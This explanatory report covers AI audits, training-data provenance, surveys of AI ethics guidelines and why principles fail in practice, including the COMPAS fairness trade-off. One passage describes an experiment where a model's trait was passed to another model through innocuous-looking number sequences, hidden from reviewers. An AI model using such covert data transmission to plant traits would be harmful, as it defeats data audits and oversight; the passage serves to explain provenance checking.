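# Auditing and Data Provenance as Checks on AI Ethics Principles

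## What are an AI audit and data provenance?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that developed it, against stated criteria. The examiner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, the terms on which others may use it and how it has changed. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of documents declaring that AI should be fair, transparent and accountable, but these documents don't show whether a given system is. Checking that requires someone to examine either what the system does or what its developer made it from.

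### How developers build a model

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large collection of numbers called weights that together turn an input, such as a question or a job application, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. They first collect training data (text, images and other material, much of it from the internet) and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, either with further examples they have selected or by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Finally, they combine the model with other components to make a system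 that people can use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface, web access and several models inside it.

Nobody writes down the rules that an AI model will follow. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the condition for rejecting an application, and an inspector can find that line. The code that runs a model mostly specifies arithmetic on numbers called weights, and it would look much the same whether the model favoured one group of applicants or treated everyone alike. The difference lies in the weights, which nobody chose one by one. So an inspector who wants to know how a model behaves has to test it, and one who wants to know why has to find out how the developer built it. Outsiders often cannot find this out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few developers are highly open, but the public and policymakers know little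 about how companies develop and test most of the advanced models.

### Principles, criteria, audits and assurance

A principle is a general value in an ethics guideline, such as fairness, that developers are expected to respect. Auditors cannot audit against a principle directly, so they need criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic et al., 2024) defines criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy to comply with a law or standard. It also requires that the auditor be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each condition from evidence available during the audit. An auditor could reach such an opinion on "The employer has calculated selection rates by sex within the past year" but not on "The tool treats applicants fairly", although calculating the rates is a much weaker requirement than fairness.

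"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it, and reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. The international standards body ISO, in its general *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and compares it with the criteria. Each comparison yields a finding of conformity or nonconformity, and the findings together support a conclusion. Measuring how often a hiring tool rejects women is therefore an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent examiner compares the figure with a requirement and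 reports whether the tool meets it. Lam and colleagues similarly distinguish audits from risk assessments, which can end in an open list of possible problems, whereas an audit must decide whether the criteria are met.

Assurance is the justified confidence that an examination gives other people in a claim about a system. Its strength depends on how much the examiner saw and how much they took on trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, whether a developer, a deployer or an outside firm does the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) restricts "audit" to examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the technology and the process together, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports a nearly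 opposite ISO convention, in which one audits processes and evaluates products.

The definition of an AI audit matters because people rely on the label. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents, published up to 2024, on audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The review also notes that independent oversight, which aviation auditors take for granted, is often missing from what people call AI audits.

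### Who does the examining

Audits are usually classified by how independent the auditor is of the organisation being audited. In ISO's terms, an organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself, or has someone do so on its behalf. A party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body, such as a certification firm or a regulator, conducts a third-party audit. A bank that examines a hiring tool before buying it is a second party, and it has more reason to look for faults that would cost it money than for faults that would harm only rejected applicants.

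Writers on AI do not all follow ISO's definitions. *Pragmatic auditing* counts another team in the same company as a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "third-party" only for auditors the audited company did not hire, such as journalists and non-profits, and calls a hired independent firm "external".

| Who examines the system | ISO | *Pragmatic auditing* | Cen and Alur |
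|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built it | First party | First party | Internal |
| Another team in the same organisation | First party | Second party | Internal |
| A customer | Second party | Second party | No separate name |
| An independent firm that the developer pays | Third party | Third party | External |
| A regulator | Third party | Third party with inside access; "black box audit" without it | Third party |

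The fourth row is the most problematic. As ISO uses the term, a third-party auditor is independent of both the developer and the user of the system, but can still be paid by the developer. Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and Lam and colleagues accept this arrangement for AI only with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Developers know their systems best and can see all of them, but Brundage and colleagues argue that they are also racing to release products, and that their safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Outside auditors face less of this pressure but often see only the public product. As a compromise, the company can run the tests and an outsider can check the evidence. Lam and colleagues favour this for large engagements and argue that it helps independence, since auditors are not assessing their own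 tests. They concede that an auditor who tests the system directly is less likely to rubber-stamp the results.

### Where the data came from

Museums have long studied a painting's provenance, its chain of owners, to help judge whether it is genuine and whether it was stolen. Training data raises similar questions, because a developer may hold a million photographs without knowing who took them, whether the photographers allowed this use, or what an earlier compiler removed. Routine filtering and deduplication change the data again, so a useful provenance record has to cover the changes as well as the source.

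Inspecting a dataset can often reveal a lot, but it does not always show what matters about the data's origin. Developers now train some models on text that other models have generated. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which never mention cats, and the second model sometimes acquired the obsession. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training, so it may not occur with other methods. A reviewer reading the numbers would have found nothing wrong, and would have had reason to look closer only with a record of which model wrote them.

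The word "provenance" is also used in discussions of how to tell whether a machine made a picture or an article. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires AI outputs to carry a machine-readable mark showing that they are artificially generated, as Davis and colleagues note. This content labelling shows that a model produced a finished item, whereas training-data provenance traces a model back to the material used to train it. Solving one problem does not solve the other, and even a perfect label on an image does not show whose photographs the developer used. The two overlap in one place, since a developer gathering new training data could use the labels to recognise machine-made material.

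### From a principle to a consequence

New York City has tried to enforce something like the principle that hiring software should be fair. Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Cen and Alur describe the law and its rules in some detail, and their account shows how much has to happen before the principle affects an employer.

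An audit begins with a criterion. "Fair" could mean that hiring software selects men and women at the same rate, makes equally few mistakes about each, or gives the same score to two applications that differ only in the name. The same tool can meet one of these criteria and fail another. New York's rules test for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two. Because the rules require nothing further, a tool that rejected older applicants could go through the whole audit without anyone noticing.

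The auditor then applies a measure, which in New York includes the impact ratio. This is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. It is harder to decide what to measure, because the rules leave open whether the auditor should assess the software alone or the whole hiring decision, including the people who read its scores. A poor measure can itself cause harm, and the UK government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may rely on metrics that could do so.

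The New York scheme looks weakest in the evidence it relies on. The auditor must normally use historical data from real applicants. Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the rules forbid the auditor to infer it, so those people are left out of the calculation. Even an employer with thousands of records may have too few usable ones for a statistically significant result, a term the rules do not fully explain. The auditor may then use test data, such as invented applications, but the rules give no guidance on how to construct it, so two competent auditors could build different data sets and reach different conclusions about the same tool.

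The law requires the examiner to be independent, but the examiner also needs skill and access, which are harder to legislate for. The UK government found that companies under audit may withhold information for commercial reasons or because they fear that sharing too much will expose their systems to attack.

An audit's results also need to be available to read. Most audits of algorithms publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because the client has insisted on confidentiality. Lam and colleagues think this makes the audits ineffective, because a company has little reason to correct a failure that no one outside hears about. New York does require a public summary. Even a published report can go out of date, however. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and yearly audits are much further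 apart than that.

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) says that those who develop or deploy a system must be able to assure others that it deserves trust, and must "face consequences" when it does not. Disclosure leads to consequences only if a regulator, a court or a customer acts on what they learn. New York's law sets penalties of up to $1,500 per instance, but whether an employer ever faces them depends on someone looking for violations.

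Each of these steps depends on the one before it, so doing one well does not make up for doing another badly. Auditors who measure the wrong ratio will miss the unfairness applicants actually face, even if their calculation is flawless, and a damning report does not protect applicants if it is shelved.

### Why behaviour and origins both need checking

So far the hiring example has concerned what the software does, and Cen and Alur give good reason to start there. Developers can train many models from the same data, depending on the design and settings, and those models may differ widely in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who has seen only the data therefore cannot tell how the finished model will treat people. The auditor needs at least black-box access, the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

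But behavioural tests cover only the cases that the auditor thought to try or that turned up among past applicants. Suppose a hiring model was trained on few examples of successful careers that began abroad, and last year's applicants were nearly all local. Its impact ratios could look excellent even if it treated foreign applicants unfairly. An auditor who knew the make-up of the training data would know to test the model on foreign applicants. Those tests would show whether there was a disparity, and the data might help explain it, which is usually the first step in correcting it.

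Accountability requires someone to answer for a result. A model's outputs show what it did but not what its developer knew or intended, and under much of US law, culpability depends partly on intent. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of "likes" in one of the formulas behind its news feed. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. The fault was in the formula rather than the data, but outputs are also insufficient for judging how a developer used training data. If a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on her books, her complaint is about something that happened before the model produced any text, and the model's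 good behaviour since then does not resolve it. Conversely, a record showing that all the training data was licensed would not explain why a job applicant was rejected.

For transparency, audits and data provenance can be used to check each other. People outside a company need some way to find out whether its statements about its training data are true and useful to them. Many developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", roughly the date of the most recent material in the training data. Cen and Alur point out that this date may hide large differences in how up to date a model is from one task to another. A user can find some of those differences by asking the model about events from different years, but needs the developer's records to learn whether sparse data caused them and which sources were sparse.

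## What do AI ethics guidelines around the world say?

AI ethics guidelines most often call for transparency, fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Researchers have surveyed the guidelines several times since 2019, and these principles ranked at or near the top almost every time. It is harder to tell how far the organisations that wrote the guidelines agree, because the surveys count different documents in different ways and two organisations can use the same word for very different demands.

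### How researchers surveyed the guidelines

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI ethics guidelines, so Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had to search for them. They began with four web pages that collect links to such documents. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", checked the first 200 results for each, and followed references from one document to the next. By April 2019 they had 84 documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted those tags into eleven principles.

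No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity were less common, with solidarity in only six.

Ienca and Vayena, two of the three researchers, repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020). They added Spanish and Dutch to the languages covered, searched the websites of 45 leading AI companies, and left out documents by intergovernmental bodies. The same five principles were the most common in the resulting 116 documents, in the same order. For part of the analysis, they used software that counted a principle as present if a document contained any word from a list. The transparency list includes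 "communication" and "showing", so a company's promise of good communication with its customers could count as transparency.

The largest survey is *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023). They merged two public inventories of guidelines, searched the web for more, and collected 200 documents from 37 countries in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Team members each coded a share of the documents by hand, then one person reviewed them all. They sorted the principles into 17 groups. Transparency appeared in 82.5 per cent of the documents, reliability and security in 78 per cent, justice in 75.5 per cent, privacy in 68.5 per cent and accountability in 67 per cent. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, which apparently reanalyses the same collection, reports labour rights in only 19.5 per cent and children's rights in 6 per cent, though it counts 46 countries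 rather than 37.

In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) looked at more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100 that they judged reliable, recent and diverse. They counted how often the names of principles occurred and found 521 occurrences, 167 of them from the United States. This method gives more weight to countries that publish a lot, and it cannot show what share of documents contains a given principle. Their list of 29 countries also includes Amsterdam as a separate entry from the Netherlands.

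Two surveys from 2026 cover more recent guidelines. Guy, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, read 80 statements current in Britain in May 2024, from organisations including Google, the BBC, law firms and the United Nations. They used 31 labels and tried to stay close to each organisation's own words. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) covers 45 national declarations and nine from international bodies, published between 2017 and 2025. A single researcher recorded which principles each declaration listed.

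### Why the counts differ

The table below gives the percentage of documents in which each survey found each principle. It includes two more early surveys. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) studied 36 prominent documents, and Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 22 guidelines. The table's figures for these two surveys come from Corrêa and colleagues.

| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Fairness or justice | Privacy | Accountability or responsibility |
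|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87 | 81 | 56 | 71 |
| *The Ethics of AI Ethics* | 22 | 68 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 87 | 84 | 64 | 68 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 83 | 76 | 69 | 67 |
| Guy and colleagues | 80 | 76 | 64 | 70 | 58 |

The share of guidelines that include privacy ranges from 56 to 97 per cent across surveys, probably in large part because the surveys chose different documents. Fjeld and colleagues picked prominent texts, which may be more thorough than the short company web pages that a broad search turns up. Corrêa and colleagues object to choosing documents by popularity, since a survey of world opinion should include obscure opinions too.

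The fall in the transparency column since 2019 could come entirely from how terms were grouped, rather than from a loss of support for the principle. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it called for explainability or interpretability, whereas Guy and colleagues gave each of those its own label. Grouping affects fairness in the same way, because the 2019 category included bias, diversity, accessibility and the right to redress, among many other things. Guy and colleagues argue that earlier researchers created part of the consensus they reported by merging terms in this way. But splitting terms can make near-synonyms look like disagreement. When a third person recoded 13 of their documents, the results matched the original coding 73 per cent of the time, so a different reader would have produced somewhat different percentages.

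Guy and colleagues compared 18 documents from before 2023 with 62 later ones. They found that mentions of lawfulness, misuse and accuracy became more common after the launch of ChatGPT, while mentions of safety and reliability became less common. Some of this shift may reflect new kinds of organisation publishing guidelines rather than a change in views. Every document in the sample from universities, law firms, health bodies and the media dates from after the launch, and all six legal documents mention lawfulness.

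The abstract of *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports "universal adoption" of accountability and privacy, at 100 per cent, but the paper's results show accountability in 63 per cent of European declarations and privacy in 50 per cent. The 100 per cent figure appears to mean that each principle is common in all four of the paper's regions, not that every declaration includes it.

### Two meanings of transparency

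Even a perfect count would show only that organisations use the same word. Corrêa and colleagues compare two company documents. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, calls for algorithmic transparency and audits, explanations of AI decisions "when appropriate", and enough information about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. The accounting firm PwC wants people to be able to "look under the hood at their underlying models", explore the training data, and see the reasoning behind each decision. A developer could go a long way towards meeting Tencent's version by publishing a clear product description, explaining selected decisions and admitting an auditor, but it would fail PwC's if it kept its training data secret.

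Ienca and Vayena found a similar split across their whole collection. Some documents are about whether experts can understand how an algorithm reaches its outputs. Others are about the conduct of the people involved, such as whether an organisation admits that it is using AI, or whether its overseers have conflicts of interest. Companies tended to treat transparency as a technical problem of explaining outputs, while public bodies, especially data protection authorities, put more weight on audits.

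National governments also differ in how they treat transparency. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, compared texts from ten countries that rank high in AI development. China's 2019 principles call for steady improvement in transparency, partly to make systems easier to audit and monitor. The British framework for automated decisions focuses more on the audience, advising officials to tailor explanations to expert or lay readers and to have a varied team scrutinise them. Israel's 2023 policy cautions that broad requirements to explain AI decisions could be technically complex and expensive, and might hold back innovation. The passages that Hooper and Lunn analysed ran from 73 to 601 words, and the shortest leave little room for a definition, let alone a test.

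Other popular principles are no clearer. The Internet Society links fairness to AI that provides opportunities for all, whereas New Zealand's AI Forum asks only that systems do not unjustly harm people. Most authors hold developers accountable for what their systems do, but some extend accountability to users and even to the algorithms.

### What the guidelines ask for on audits and data

Jobin and colleagues found that auditing was mainly advocated by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions. The suggested auditors included internal units, customers, independent third parties and governments. Four of the 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* mentioned certification of AI products, which would normally require someone to examine the products.

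Many guidelines call for disclosure but don't agree on what to disclose. The candidates Jobin and colleagues list include source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, the evidence for using AI and the money invested in it. The most common concern about training data is quality, and documents that discuss bias tend to call for accurate, complete and diverse data. Jobin and colleagues point out that this can conflict with the popular demand that people control how others use their data, because a developer who needs more varied data will want more data from more people.

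National documents differ on consent. Under the heading of privacy, Corrêa and colleagues cite an Indian discussion paper that calls for greater public awareness so that people can consent effectively, and a 2018 Chinese white paper that accepts the use of AI to obtain information beyond what people have agreed to share.

The rights of people whose work ends up in training data get little attention in these guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues have a group for intellectual property, but they define it as concerning rights over AI products and their outputs, which offers little help to a novelist who suspects a company of training on her books. Nearly all of the guidelines predate ChatGPT, which may explain the emphasis.

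Governments often refer to two international texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, had a list of five principles when Tidjon and Khomh examined it in 2022:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
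- accountability

The G20 group of large economies drew its own principles from this list. Tidjon and Khomh criticise both lists for omitting privacy and responsibility, but they compared the names of principles, and "human-centred values" could cover privacy.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Its ten main principles are based on human rights. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) predicts that it will influence many of UNESCO's 194 member states, and notes that Latin American and Caribbean countries expressly aligned themselves with it in their Santiago Declaration. UNESCO also has an Ethical Impact Assessment, which *Ethics Without Teeth?* cites as an example of a mechanism digital platforms could use to assess their systems.

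### Who writes the guidelines, and who is missing

Governments and companies each produced 24 per cent of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, more than civil society groups, other non-profit organisations or universities. Companies were the largest source in North America, with 24 of 69 documents, while universities and other academic institutions wrote five of the eleven from China. Two-thirds of all 200 documents name no author. In the 2019 survey, 24 of the 84 guidelines were meant for the issuing organisation's own staff, members or similar groups.

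What guidelines include depends partly on who wrote them. In Guy and colleagues' sample, 13 of 16 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies mention accountability, compared with six of 16 from technology companies. Human rights appear in 14 and five, respectively. Eleven of the technology companies' documents mention fairness, but only five mention bias or discrimination, which are more specific and easier to measure. Gaps this wide are unlikely to be accidental, although the samples are too small for statistical tests and government documents are often longer, which gives them room for more principles.

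The geographic distribution is even more uneven. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Four years later, Europe and North America still accounted for about two-thirds of the 200 documents in the larger collection, while seven came from Latin America and one from Africa. India had one document, China had eleven and the United States had 58, although China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019.

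Some of this imbalance comes from how the teams searched. None of them searched in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi, and a search for "guidelines" misses other kinds of text. Corrêa and colleagues note that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection and privacy laws, which their search was not designed to find. *Ethics Without Teeth?* includes African declarations and reports that more than 75 per cent of them mention privacy, transparency and inclusion, while half call for retraining workers or promoting research. But it chose countries for their prominence in earlier surveys, which had almost no African documents, so it is unclear how well its selection represents the continent.

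### How many offer a method or call for binding rules

Corrêa and colleagues also classified the 200 documents by purpose. Ninety-six per cent set out norms or recommendations, and 2 per cent included practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or software for reducing bias. Just over half only made recommendations to others. Another 24 per cent committed an organisation or industry to regulating itself, and 20 per cent proposed state regulation.

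Nine documents, or 4.5 per cent, called for legally binding rules. Most of the documents reviewed did not come from governments, which alone can make such rules, but even among those that did, the share was only 18.7 per cent. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for six of the nine.

These figures stop in 2022, so they miss later legislation such as the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Some surveys of guidelines, including Ienca and Vayena's, also exclude legislation by design, so a government that moves from principles to law can drop out of the count.

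Tidjon and Khomh searched separately for implementations and found 121 from only 14 countries, whereas the principles came from 29. About half of the implementations (61) were further guidelines, laws, standards or governance frameworks, which the researchers describe as more abstract. The rest were 28 pieces of software, 16 methods of assessing algorithms, ten training courses and six checklists.

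One guideline, by Kaminski and colleagues, breaks a value into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observable facts that an inspector could look for. For transparency, one criterion is that the developer discloses the origin of its datasets, and a possible indicator is whether the data is documented. The observable facts include an understandable log of all training data and a record of successive versions of each dataset.

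## Why does agreement on a principle not settle what to do?

A company can sincerely endorse fairness and still sell a hiring tool that treats people unfairly. Researchers have offered three main explanations: developers face few consequences for ignoring a principle, a principle such as fairness can include requirements that no system can meet all at once, and developers have few usable methods for putting principles into practice. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so it matters how well the evidence supports each one.

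### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors have worked for decades with four shared principles: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. Many AI guidelines closely resemble this list. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that they will work as well, because AI development lacks four things that help principles work in medicine: common aims, a professional history, proven methods of applying principles, and legal accountability.

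Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health. Doctors disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but they have a fiduciary duty to act in their patients' best interests. An AI company's fiduciary duty is mainly to its shareholders, and the people its product affects may not be its customers. A rejected job applicant, for instance, has usually never dealt with the company that made the hiring software. To the objection that hospitals have budgets too and that private companies develop many drugs, Mittelstadt answers that they do so under strict regulation that protects patients, while AI developers faced comparable rules only in some areas, such as data protection.

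Medicine has also had longer to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers will find it harder to build up such norms because they may never learn how their design choices affected strangers, while doctors often see the effects of their decisions soon afterwards.

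Hospital ethics committees and professional boards work out what the principles require in difficult cases. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The ACM and the IEEE, two of the largest professional associations in computing, can expel a member, but in most countries that person can keep writing software.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the comparison and asks whom ethical rules could bind when AI has no regulated profession. One answer is the organisation. New York's hiring law, for example, binds employers, whoever wrote the software. Mittelstadt recommends something similar because employers limit what their developers can do, but he would also license the developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition. He accepts that principles would count as a success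 if they led to binding duties towards users, so his argument is against relying on principles alone. It is weaker wherever legislators have since created such duties.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff puts more weight on commercial incentives. A company that skips ethical questions saves time, which is valuable in its industry, and if it breaks a guideline, it risks some of its reputation and perhaps its membership of an association. Hagendorff also argues that guidelines can delay binding rules, because companies use them to persuade legislators that the industry already regulates itself.

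There are exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after its employees protested. Hagendorff accepts that such protests can have genuine ethical motives, but adds that a damaged reputation also costs money, so the withdrawal can still fit an economic explanation. That explanation is hard to test because it covers both companies that ignore ethics and companies that act on it.

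### Does reading a code change what developers decide?

The ACM describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision-making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They asked each participant to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

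Everyone then answered the same 11 questions about dilemmas at work, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. The researchers took most of the dilemmas from an online forum for programmers and the rest from an earlier study of business students. One dilemma was whether to copy company data to a personal hard drive to finish a job at home or stay late at the office. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any question, among either students or professionals.

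This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. On some questions, the code could make little difference. When asked about the hard drive, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code already chose to stay late. On a question about the responsibility to report a problem, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code (71 per cent) chose the first of the two actions, compared with 33 of the 56 without it (59 per cent), but the groups were too small to tell whether the gap was due to chance. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to a general reminder. Finally, participants predicted what they would do, and they might act differently with a deadline and a manager.

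*The Ethics of AI Ethics* takes the result to show that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", which goes too far. Murphy-Hill said more carefully, in an announcement by his university (NC State, 2018), that the team was "unable to find any effect". Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

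A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites may help explain the disagreement. It found that a code made a discernible difference only when an organisation built it into its culture and enforced it. The imaginary company in the ACM experiment had no penalties, so the null result is consistent with this finding but does not confirm it. Confirming it would require another group of developers who expected someone to check their decisions.

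McNamara and colleagues did find that students who mentioned a related news story gave better answers to one dilemma. The dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to emit less pollution when regulators were testing them. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to build the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest teaching developers about such cases, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

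### When two measures of fairness conflict

A regulator that enforced fairness with heavy fines would still have to tell companies what to do. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people with different political and philosophical beliefs can reasonably interpret it in conflicting ways. Turning the principle into a technical requirement takes several decisions, and he argues that each needs its own justification. Broad support for fairness therefore doesn't imply support for any particular test of it.

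In 2016, such a dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since roughly equal shares of the black and white defendants with that rating did reoffend. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program that passes Northpointe's test must make at least one kind of error at different rates for the two groups.

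An invented example shows why. A program flags people as likely to have some outcome, such as reoffending. In group A, 50 per cent of people have the outcome, and in group B, 20 per cent do. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people the program flags have the outcome (its precision), and it fails to flag 20 per cent of those who have it (its miss rate). The results for 1,000 people in each group are as follows.

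| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the program flags. Someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though the program is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of people with the outcome.

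Chouldechova states the relationship as an identity, an equation that holds for any such program. If p is the share of a group that has the outcome, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Each part corresponds to a step in the table. The program correctly flags a share of the group equal to p × (1 − miss rate). At a precision of 80 per cent, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent.

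The calculation doesn't depend on how the program works or on whether its developer is prejudiced. Better predictions would lower both rates, but group A's rate would stay four times group B's as long as precision and miss rates are equal across the groups and the program still flags some people wrongly.

So an auditor or legislator has to decide which inequality to accept. They could keep precision and miss rates equal and accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. They could instead keep precision at 80 per cent and lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, but the program could then flag only 125 people in group A and would miss 400 of the 500 who have the outcome. The remaining option is to equalise both error rates and give up equal precision. If group B's false positive rate rose to 20 per cent, the program would wrongly flag 160 of its members, and a flag would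 be right 80 per cent of the time in group A but only 50 per cent in group B.

The best choice depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. If a court jails them, wrong flags do the most obvious harm. Chouldechova points out that some officials instead use risk scores to decide who should get help, and then the people the program misses go without it. For penalties, Chouldechova leans towards giving up equal precision, at least in some cases. In the COMPAS data, matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffended. Allowing even a small difference in precision made many more combinations of error rates possible. A legislator could therefore avoid the harshest trade-offs by limiting how far each measure may differ between groups, instead of requiring exact equality on one.

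New York's impact ratio is a different measure, which compares the rates at which groups are selected. If the program were choosing people to hire, it would select 500 from group A and 200 from group B, giving group B a ratio of 0.4. An auditor could report that figure as evidence of unfairness while the developer truthfully advertised equal precision. If a law requires only that a tool be fair, the developer can pick the measure on which its tool does best.

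Using the identity also means treating recorded reoffending as actual reoffending. In the COMPAS records for 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. But police never solve many crimes. Chouldechova cites national figures showing that they cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than the other, the recorded rates will be misleading, and so will any fairness measure an auditor calculates from them.

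### An uneven supply of tools

Even a developer with a clear criterion needs a way to meet it. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) looked for methods developers could use. They checked more than 1,000 search results, reviewed 425 sources, and arranged what they found in a grid. The rows were the four principles of medical ethics and "explicability", which covers explanation and accountability. The columns were seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring the finished system.

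The tools clustered in a few of the 35 cells. The largest group was for explaining a system's outputs during testing, probably because explanation looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. Nearly all the tools for doing good were for the planning stages, and very few were for when a system goes into use. A team could therefore consult the public about its plans but have little help finding out how the product affected people. Morley and colleagues warn that developers may include principles in the business case and then remove them during coding, before release.

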